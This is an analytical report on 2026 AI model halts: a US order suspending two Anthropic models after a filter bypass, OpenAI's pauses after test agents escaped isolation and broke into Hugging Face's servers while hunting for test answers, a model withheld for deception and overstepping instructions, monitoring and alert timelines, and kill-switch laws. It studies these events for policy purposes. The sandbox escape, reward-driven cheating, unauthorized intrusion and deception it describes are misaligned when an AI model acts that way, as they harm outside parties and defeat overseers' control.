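Scoring starts with capability gain and stops there if that score is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe. The same bypass would be rated informational today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

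The June bypass would presumably also have scored zero, if Anthropic's tests are right. The criterion is a sensible guide to whether halting one model will help, because it comes close to testing what a substitute could do, but it is a worse guide to whether an ability is dangerous. If all the leading models leak the same harmful ability, each developer can point to the others and rate its own leak as harmless. As more models gain an ability, the case for fixing any one of them seems to weaken, even though the total danger grows.

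### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

If the government was worried about the ability itself, it had reason to restrict the closest substitutes too. It did so in one case, in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

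OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). To vet the companies, OpenAI suggested names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal way to release models, saying it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them.

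The strongest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a near substitute. It was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. Roytburg and Nolan place it slightly behind Mythos 5.

Between 26 June and 1 July, the request did extend the halt, because customers who had lost Fable 5 could not switch to GPT-5.6 unless they were on the list. But the timing does not fit a plan to close off substitutes. OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's shutdown. Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July, while GPT-5.6, its nearest rival, stayed restricted until 9 July, when OpenAI released it to the public after what Fortune (2026) describes as a green light from the government. GPT-5.5, which had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, stayed on the market throughout.

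The request looks more like the same test applied to the next powerful model. Anthropic had warned that a consistent standard would delay every new release, and the GPT-5.6 delay was a mild example. It was also far less disruptive than the Fable 5 shutdown, because no business had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

### Where the users went

The most detailed public figures on switching come from the router OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of its daily data, groups input tokens by supplier and by week. The order came on the Friday of the second week.

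| Share of OpenRouter's input tokens | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | MiniMax | Xiaomi | All suppliers, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 24 |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 15.6% | 14.3% | 29 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 32 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 32 |

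*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai, took Anthropic's share, but the figures support this only weakly. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, came out on 16 June and would have won customers even without the suspension. MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points of share between the second and fourth weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although no MiniMax model had been suspended.

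The daily figures are also evidence against the theory that Fable 5's users switched to GLM because of the order. If they had, GLM's traffic should have jumped that weekend or on Monday 15 June. Instead, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 50 billion tokens that Monday, below its daily average of 63 billion earlier in the month. Traffic jumped on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

GLM's share was also never zero in those numbers. The weekly table seems to count only GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.1 included, the family's share rose from roughly 1% in the second week to 7% in the fourth. The analysis also wrongly dates Fable 5's return to 3 July instead of 1 July and puts GLM-5.2's release one day after the ban instead of four.

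Anthropic's fall looks smaller in absolute terms. Its traffic dropped about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. Fable 5 launched in the second week, and Anthropic had handled only about 4.6 trillion tokens the week before. So even without its two best models, the company handled more traffic on OpenRouter at the end of June than at the beginning. But had it kept its 20.7% share, it would have handled about a trillion more tokens in the last week. That is an upper estimate of the traffic that moved or never came, since some of the launch-week use was probably people trying out a new model.

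The most likely explanation is that many Fable 5 users moved to another Claude model. They could use Opus 4.8 without a new contract, and it behaved in familiar ways, but it was weaker. Tom's Hardware reported that Fable 5 scored 1,587 on a test of long office projects, against 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. If these scores work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 about 79% of the time and GLM-5.2 about 86%.

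Data on business spending cover more ordinary customers than OpenRouter does. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from the payments company Ramp, reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share was almost flat at 39.5%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic's share rose again in July, to 43.5%. These figures count a business as a customer however little it spends, so they would miss a company that kept its Anthropic account but moved half its work elsewhere.

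Some spending may well have moved away from Anthropic during the halt. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses card payments by the company's own customers, puts OpenAI narrowly ahead in June, with 49.9% of AI spending to Anthropic's 47.6%, and Anthropic at 67.9% in July. That would fit a temporary loss of business, but total AI spending in the sample fell by about 40% from May to June and then doubled, and a few large bills can swing the shares in a sample that volatile.

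Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

Few businesses had come to depend on Fable 5 when it was suspended, three days after its public release. Even in the month after its return, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic. Analysts and investors told Hammond that usage was low mainly because of the model's price and because older models were good enough for most work, with political uncertainty a lesser factor. Suspending a model that had handled half of Anthropic's traffic for a year would be a much harder test of businesses' ability to switch.

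### What the order won, and what it did to the danger

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity and to work on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

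Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years when the order came, and American and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had also publicly argued that governments should be able to block unacceptably risky models. The order probably sped up and widened existing cooperation. The new classifier is the clearest gain, especially if Sacks is right that the company had first refused to fix the problem.

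The government's leverage over Anthropic does not seem to have come mainly from customers' ability to switch providers easily. Ramp's figures show no exodus of customers, and the company had other reasons to settle quickly. It could not legally offer its best model to foreign users without a licence, and it had just filed to go public, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Months later, its prospectus listed the June order as a business risk that could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

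The order may also have given the government leverage over other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after its rival's models were suspended.

The effect on the danger was much smaller. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So for the behaviour in Amazon's report, the fix mainly changes which Claude model answers. It also interrupts more harmless coding work than before, but may still be worth having if it makes the next, more serious bypass harder to find.

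The halt closed off one possible route to a universal jailbreak for two and a half weeks. That gave people time to find out how bad the problem was, which is what a short emergency halt is for. But it also took the models away from people using them for defence. Mythos 5's partners lost it for two weeks or more, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's filters, and partners outside the United States waited longer than American ones to get it back. Krikorian illustrates the value of this defensive work with the Firefox team, which used Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release.

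### How critics and defenders read it

Most security experts who commented publicly criticized the restrictions, and about 80 signed an open letter asking the White House to lift them. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that they argued comparable abilities already existed elsewhere, so the shutdown took the models away from defenders without removing the risk. Krikorian adds that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. He argues that "friction is not safety", though he grants that a control can buy time.

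A second complaint was that the order was unfair. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and some observers suspected that the real target was Anthropic itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did little to dispel that suspicion when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. If the suspicion was correct, the availability of substitutes let the government punish one company while its customers carried on working.

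Defenders of the order replied that the government had tried persuasion first. Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said a company that keeps describing its product "as a munition" should expect a government to believe it eventually.

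The order's critics and defenders were partly answering different questions. The critics' view of the danger is well supported, since nothing made public suggests that the order denied attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. The defenders have a better case on the company's conduct, but it depends on a private conversation that the two sides describe differently.

### The advice to keep a second supplier

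The obvious lesson for customers was not to rely on a single model. *Quantitative Analysis* collects such advice, including a recommendation from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that companies check their exposure to export controls before they buy. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes developers wondering whether it was safe to build on any one closed provider. These developers also had other complaints, such as the requirement that Anthropic keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

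A second supplier would have helped only partly in June. Companies with GPT-5.5 on standby kept working, though with a weaker model, while those waiting for GPT-5.6 as their equivalent of Fable 5 faced government intervention again. Protection against US government orders in general requires an open-weight model or a non-American supplier, and in June the strongest candidates were Chinese. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected some foreign customers to move gradually to models from their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative of its own.

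Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do that in June, it could have kept both models running for Americans. The same checks would make a future order less disruptive in the United States, and therefore easier to issue.

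There is little sign that American businesses quickly followed the advice. In July, 6.1% of the AI-using businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up only 0.2 percentage points from June. Among the software companies and startups in Slash's small sample, the share paying both OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July.

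## OpenAI's halts after its agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Over the next ten weeks OpenAI stopped tests, paused training and withheld a model that was due for release. OpenAI was halting its own work because of how its models had behaved, whereas the June order had stopped two models because of what people might do with them. The halts did not take away anything customers were already using. How much they hurt OpenAI depended mostly on what its rivals did in the meantime.

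### How long the breach went unnoticed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a very hard test of hacking skill, without all the safeguards that OpenAI's public products have. An unnamed research model that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the intrusion. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, shared what they learned, and looked for the test's answers on other companies' computers.

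OpenAI thinks its training had encouraged this. Training had rewarded some elaborate forms of cheating, and the agents seldom gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had obtained the answer days earlier but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. Some other agents recognized that the intrusion was wrong and refused to join.

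An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One team at OpenAI saw instances of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related system failure in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Testing resumed after repairs. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July, over odd activity in the company's own network, and investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

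OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were inside another company's servers, and the discovery came 55 days after the first unauthorized internet access. The op-ed *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives four days, which roughly matches the length of the attack's main phase.

Perez's survey of AI incidents, described earlier, found that when no one stopped a system, the usual reason was a lack of legal authority or technical means. OpenAI had both the whole time, but the people in charge didn't know there was anything to stop. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill introduced in Congress that month would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. That requirement alone would not have ended this breach sooner.

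### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI describes most of the halts below in its incident report and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated the research model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| What OpenAI halted | For how long |
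|---|---|
| The hacking tests in progress | OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July |
| Research runs in which a leading model could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited version returned "fairly quickly"; staff reviewed the rest one by one |
| The research model behind most of the breach | Isolated at first, then deactivated |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
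| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Many tests and training runs of Astra, the next flagship model | Until each one met stricter security rules |

TechSpot noted that OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had started or when normal work would resume, so outsiders must largely take the company's word for the two weeks.

The halts did not cover the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general sale, although the model had a part in the breach. In the tests, agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public data set. OpenAI relied on safeguards to restrain the public version. In a test it built after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.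 That is a decent argument for leaving Sol on sale, though customers who build their own agents through the API don't necessarily reproduce that set-up.

Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had a second reason to slow it. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model over its hacking ability.

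The slowdown was short. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and released it as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold and cited stronger protections against harmful use.

### An alert, then thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI also changed how it decides to stop a run. Under the procedure it described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which search the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't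 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff can stop a model if they are unsure whether it is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. In early July, however, testing restarted before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

Such a rule is practical in OpenAI's own laboratory, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. If OpenAI applied it to a public model, thousands of businesses would lose access whenever staff couldn't clear an alert in half an hour. A similarly cautious rule might become practical for public models if most customers had working backups.

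If raising an alert takes half an hour and deciding how to respond takes another half hour, an agent could still have about an hour to act. On 11 July alone, the agents stole credentials from Hugging Face and became able to run commands on its servers, so an hour is an improvement but still a significant delay. OpenAI says it wants the most severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

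OpenAI had moved some way towards that by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Most of the delay now comes from recognizing a problem and deciding what to do about it.

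A timely halt therefore depends on monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its researchers had used what they learned from the investigation to improve their monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the result gives little idea of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. The system also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

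Anthropic's published results suggest how much monitoring can miss. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* cites a test in which Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The nonprofit METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has patched. Anthropic designed the simulated attacks for the test, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour may be higher.

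Outside ratings of developers' preparations are poor. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices, which found that few leading laboratories had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. Some may have unpublished plans. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on overall safety, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI announced its training pause six weeks after that story appeared, so a weak written commitment did not prevent a halt, though it may have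 left the company freer to choose how long the halt lasted.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

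The fault was closely tied to the model's main selling point. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence had also driven the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed the research model responsible for most of that breach, but two months later another of its models had a similar problem.

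The public lost little from the decision. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. As with GPT-5.6 in June, no business depended on the new model yet. Customers who wanted a better model waited until November for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in the Gray Swan tests described earlier. The extra time may have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

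Substitution did little to undo this halt, because customers who kept using GPT-6 Astra avoided the particular faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. But a customer who switched providers to get a more autonomous model could have ended up with one that behaved worse. OpenAI's standard did not apply to other providers, and in December Grok 4.7 was available to anyone despite cheating in about half of its runs in the same tests.

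Also, withholding a release protects only the people who would have used the model or been harmed by its public use. The model that harmed Hugging Face was never going to be released. The measures that addressed the danger from unreleased models were the training pause, the stricter isolation and the alert procedure.

### What rivals changed

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, but Anthropic did not follow. Four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report which concluded that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, "but neither is stopping". The leading developers signed a joint letter in favour of pacing development.

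Anthropic had also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after a misconfigured evaluation run by a third party gave them an internet connection they weren't supposed to have. Axios points out that they therefore did not technically escape, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. That difference is relevant when judging the two companies' test environments, but it matters less for judging the models, because in both cases agents entered other people's systems while working on a task.

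If the tendency comes from training methods that several developers share, it is harder to separate the danger of one model from a danger common to many. Deactivating one research model ends the danger from that model, but OpenAI or another laboratory can produce another dangerous one. OpenAI's pause could make its own laboratory safer but did not make others safer, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

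The two-week pause gave competitors time. In December, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days. Two weeks is about 15% of that gap, and a closed rival may be much closer. OpenAI probably lost less than two weeks of progress, since it moved staff to security and alignment work and kept some research going. It nevertheless described "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a later post, summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone could lose ground. It gave no figure, and it was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals.

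Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models behave.

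### Whether OpenAI lost customers

There is very little evidence that the halts changed how many customers OpenAI had. Slash's card-payment data, discussed in the previous section, show a large shift in spending towards Anthropic in July, but this can't be attributed to the breach, let alone to the halts that followed it. Anthropic's Fable 5 had returned at the start of that month, and OpenAI acknowledged its role in the breach only on 21 July.

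By September OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra was straining its computing capacity. Customers therefore probably hadn't left in large numbers. But the demand doesn't show whether people approved of the pause, because they were signing up for a powerful new model, and OpenAI might have gained even more customers if it had released Astra earlier.

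The closed sign-ups are also a real example of how limited capacity can keep users from switching providers, as described earlier. If another provider had halted its best model that week, its heaviest individual users could not have moved to ChatGPT Pro.

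## The AI Kill Switch Act and other legal powers to stop a model

No US statute lets an agency switch off a running AI model because it is dangerous. The government used an export rule to halt Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI halted its own work in July without an order. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill that would give an agency this power. Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require the largest AI companies to maintain shutdown controls and could order a company to use them after certain incidents.

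### Which companies the bill covers, and what they must be able to do

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, if they offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*). Customers of a halted model could therefore move to a smaller provider that has no legal duty to maintain an off switch.

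The revenue test would also exempt every new model until at least the following January if it applies to each model separately. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant the combined revenue of a company's large models. DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could clarify this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

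Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS must also consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or disabling one ability. The same list includes moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, so a safe halt under the bill can involve some substitution.

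### What would justify an order

DHS could issue an order only after determining that one of four things had happened outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
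- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system got out of control, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own parameters.

All four categories concern the system's own conduct, so DHS has no clear grounds for an order if criminals misuse an obedient model. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claim that the bill addresses both the OpenAI breach and the problem that led to the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text doesn't support the claim about the June case, which concerned a bypass of Fable 5's filters. The government did not accuse the model of hiding anything or resisting control. DHS could try to stretch the fourth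 category to cover a model that breaks its developer's rules at a user's request, but a court might well disagree.

It is less clear whether the bill would apply to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. It could add that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applies when a test goes wrong.

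### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding that an incident had occurred. The order would then go to "the covered entity at issue". This wording may allow DHS to halt several of that company's models at once, but it does not allow DHS to halt a rival's model. Halting several models would matter if customers were likely to switch to an older model from the same company, as many Fable 5 users probably did in June.

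The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration and DHS five days to respond, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a mistaken order could keep a model off for a week before DHS had to reconsider it. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for turning the model back on.

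After a hearing, a company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the technology. For Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, it is about 11% of one day's revenue. A very large developer could afford to keep a profitable model running and pay the fine, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

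In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which deals with transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Lieu has said he would reject a law that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

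### Stop powers in other countries

Perez's survey, published in September and revised in October, covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those can be used to stop a running system. The other four provide for stopping a service or a customer's use of it, for example by suspending a chatbot or revoking a licence.

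| Law | What permits an order | What one order reaches | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | An incident caused by the system's own conduct | One company | None for DHS to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission's decision that a measure is needed | One provider's general-purpose model | None for the Commission to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A finding that an AI system breaks the rules and presents a risk | One system | Operator must correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most |
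| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The developer, provider or user who receives the request | None |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | One system | None for the authority to act |
| Vietnam, same law, Article 35 | A finding that older systems risk serious harm | Systems already running when the law took effect | Power expires in 2027 |

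Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies directly to a general-purpose model, the kind that other companies build products on. It lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The request is binding in practice because a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion. The American penalty would take more than three months to reach that amount.

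The EU Act also requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, but the business using the system controls it, and no public authority can press it.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can tell a company to activate an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An official could therefore legally demand a halt that the company has no technical means to carry out.

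China's rules are mainly designed to control information. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. A provider of human-like chatbots must limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat. These powers also apply to one service at a time.

### One dangerous ability in three models

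Suppose a regulator tests model A and finds that it can take over a water plant's control software. Models B and C, from two other companies, can do the same, and C is open-weight. Nobody has used any of them in an attack yet.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could not order any of the three models halted, because a dangerous ability discovered in a test is not an incident. If A then broke into a water plant against its operator's instructions, DHS could order its developer to stop it the same day, but only if DHS knew about the break-in, which the developer would have 15 days to report. After the halt, a router could send A's users to B within seconds, and DHS could not order B halted until B also caused an incident.

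DHS would have even less control over C. If C caused an incident and a large American company hosted it, DHS could order that company to stop but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. In an interview his office publicized in August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That is a fair reason to start with closed models, at least until open ones catch up.

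The European Commission could act before an attack. The EU AI Act's scientific panel could alert the EU's AI Office to the risk, and the Commission could then request the withdrawal of all three models, though it would need a separate measure for each provider. The Act sets no deadline for this, and evaluating three models could easily take months. B's developer might act sooner if it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable.

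If a company had built A into a high-risk product that broke the Act's rules, a national authority could give the operator at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the EU found a national measure against the product justified, every other member state would have to restrict it too. The product could therefore be restricted in all 27 countries without any restriction on a product built on B.

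In theory, South Korea could act fastest, because one agency head could send requests to all three developers, and to the companies using their models, on the same day. But it would be hard to show that harm was imminent if the only evidence were a test.

The Vietnamese authority's powers would depend on when each model entered service. If all three were running before the law took effect on 1 March 2026, the authority could request their suspension because of the risk alone. That power lasts until March 2027, or September 2027 for systems in healthcare, education and finance. For any newer model, the authority would have to wait for a serious incident.

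None of these laws provides for a single order against every model with the same ability. Officials in the EU or South Korea could achieve something similar by issuing several orders, but they would have to identify every substitute first, and new substitutes could appear while they worked.

If models from several providers share a dangerous ability, an order to halt them all would also remove the backups that make a halt tolerable. A better order might require every provider to block only that ability, leaving the models available for other work. The Kill Switch bill mentions disabling a single ability, but an order under it would still apply only to the company involved in the incident.

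The bill is better suited to dangers specific to one model, such as when A tends to deceive its monitors and B doesn't seem to. The main risk is that B has the same tendency and nobody has caught it yet.

### Arguments over a government switch

Supporters of the bill point out that no law guarantees that companies can stop their own models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the bill would close this gap (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, so the larger developers probably have most of the required controls already. The bigger change would be the government's power to order companies to use them.

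The June order is a good argument for writing the power to stop a model into law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Rejecting the bill would leave the government with the export powers it used in June. The Kill Switch Act would not repeal those powers, but it would at least require a defined incident and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court.

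Critics doubt the bill's standard is clear enough. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does specify who would use the switch, and its threshold of ten deaths or $100 million is reasonably precise.

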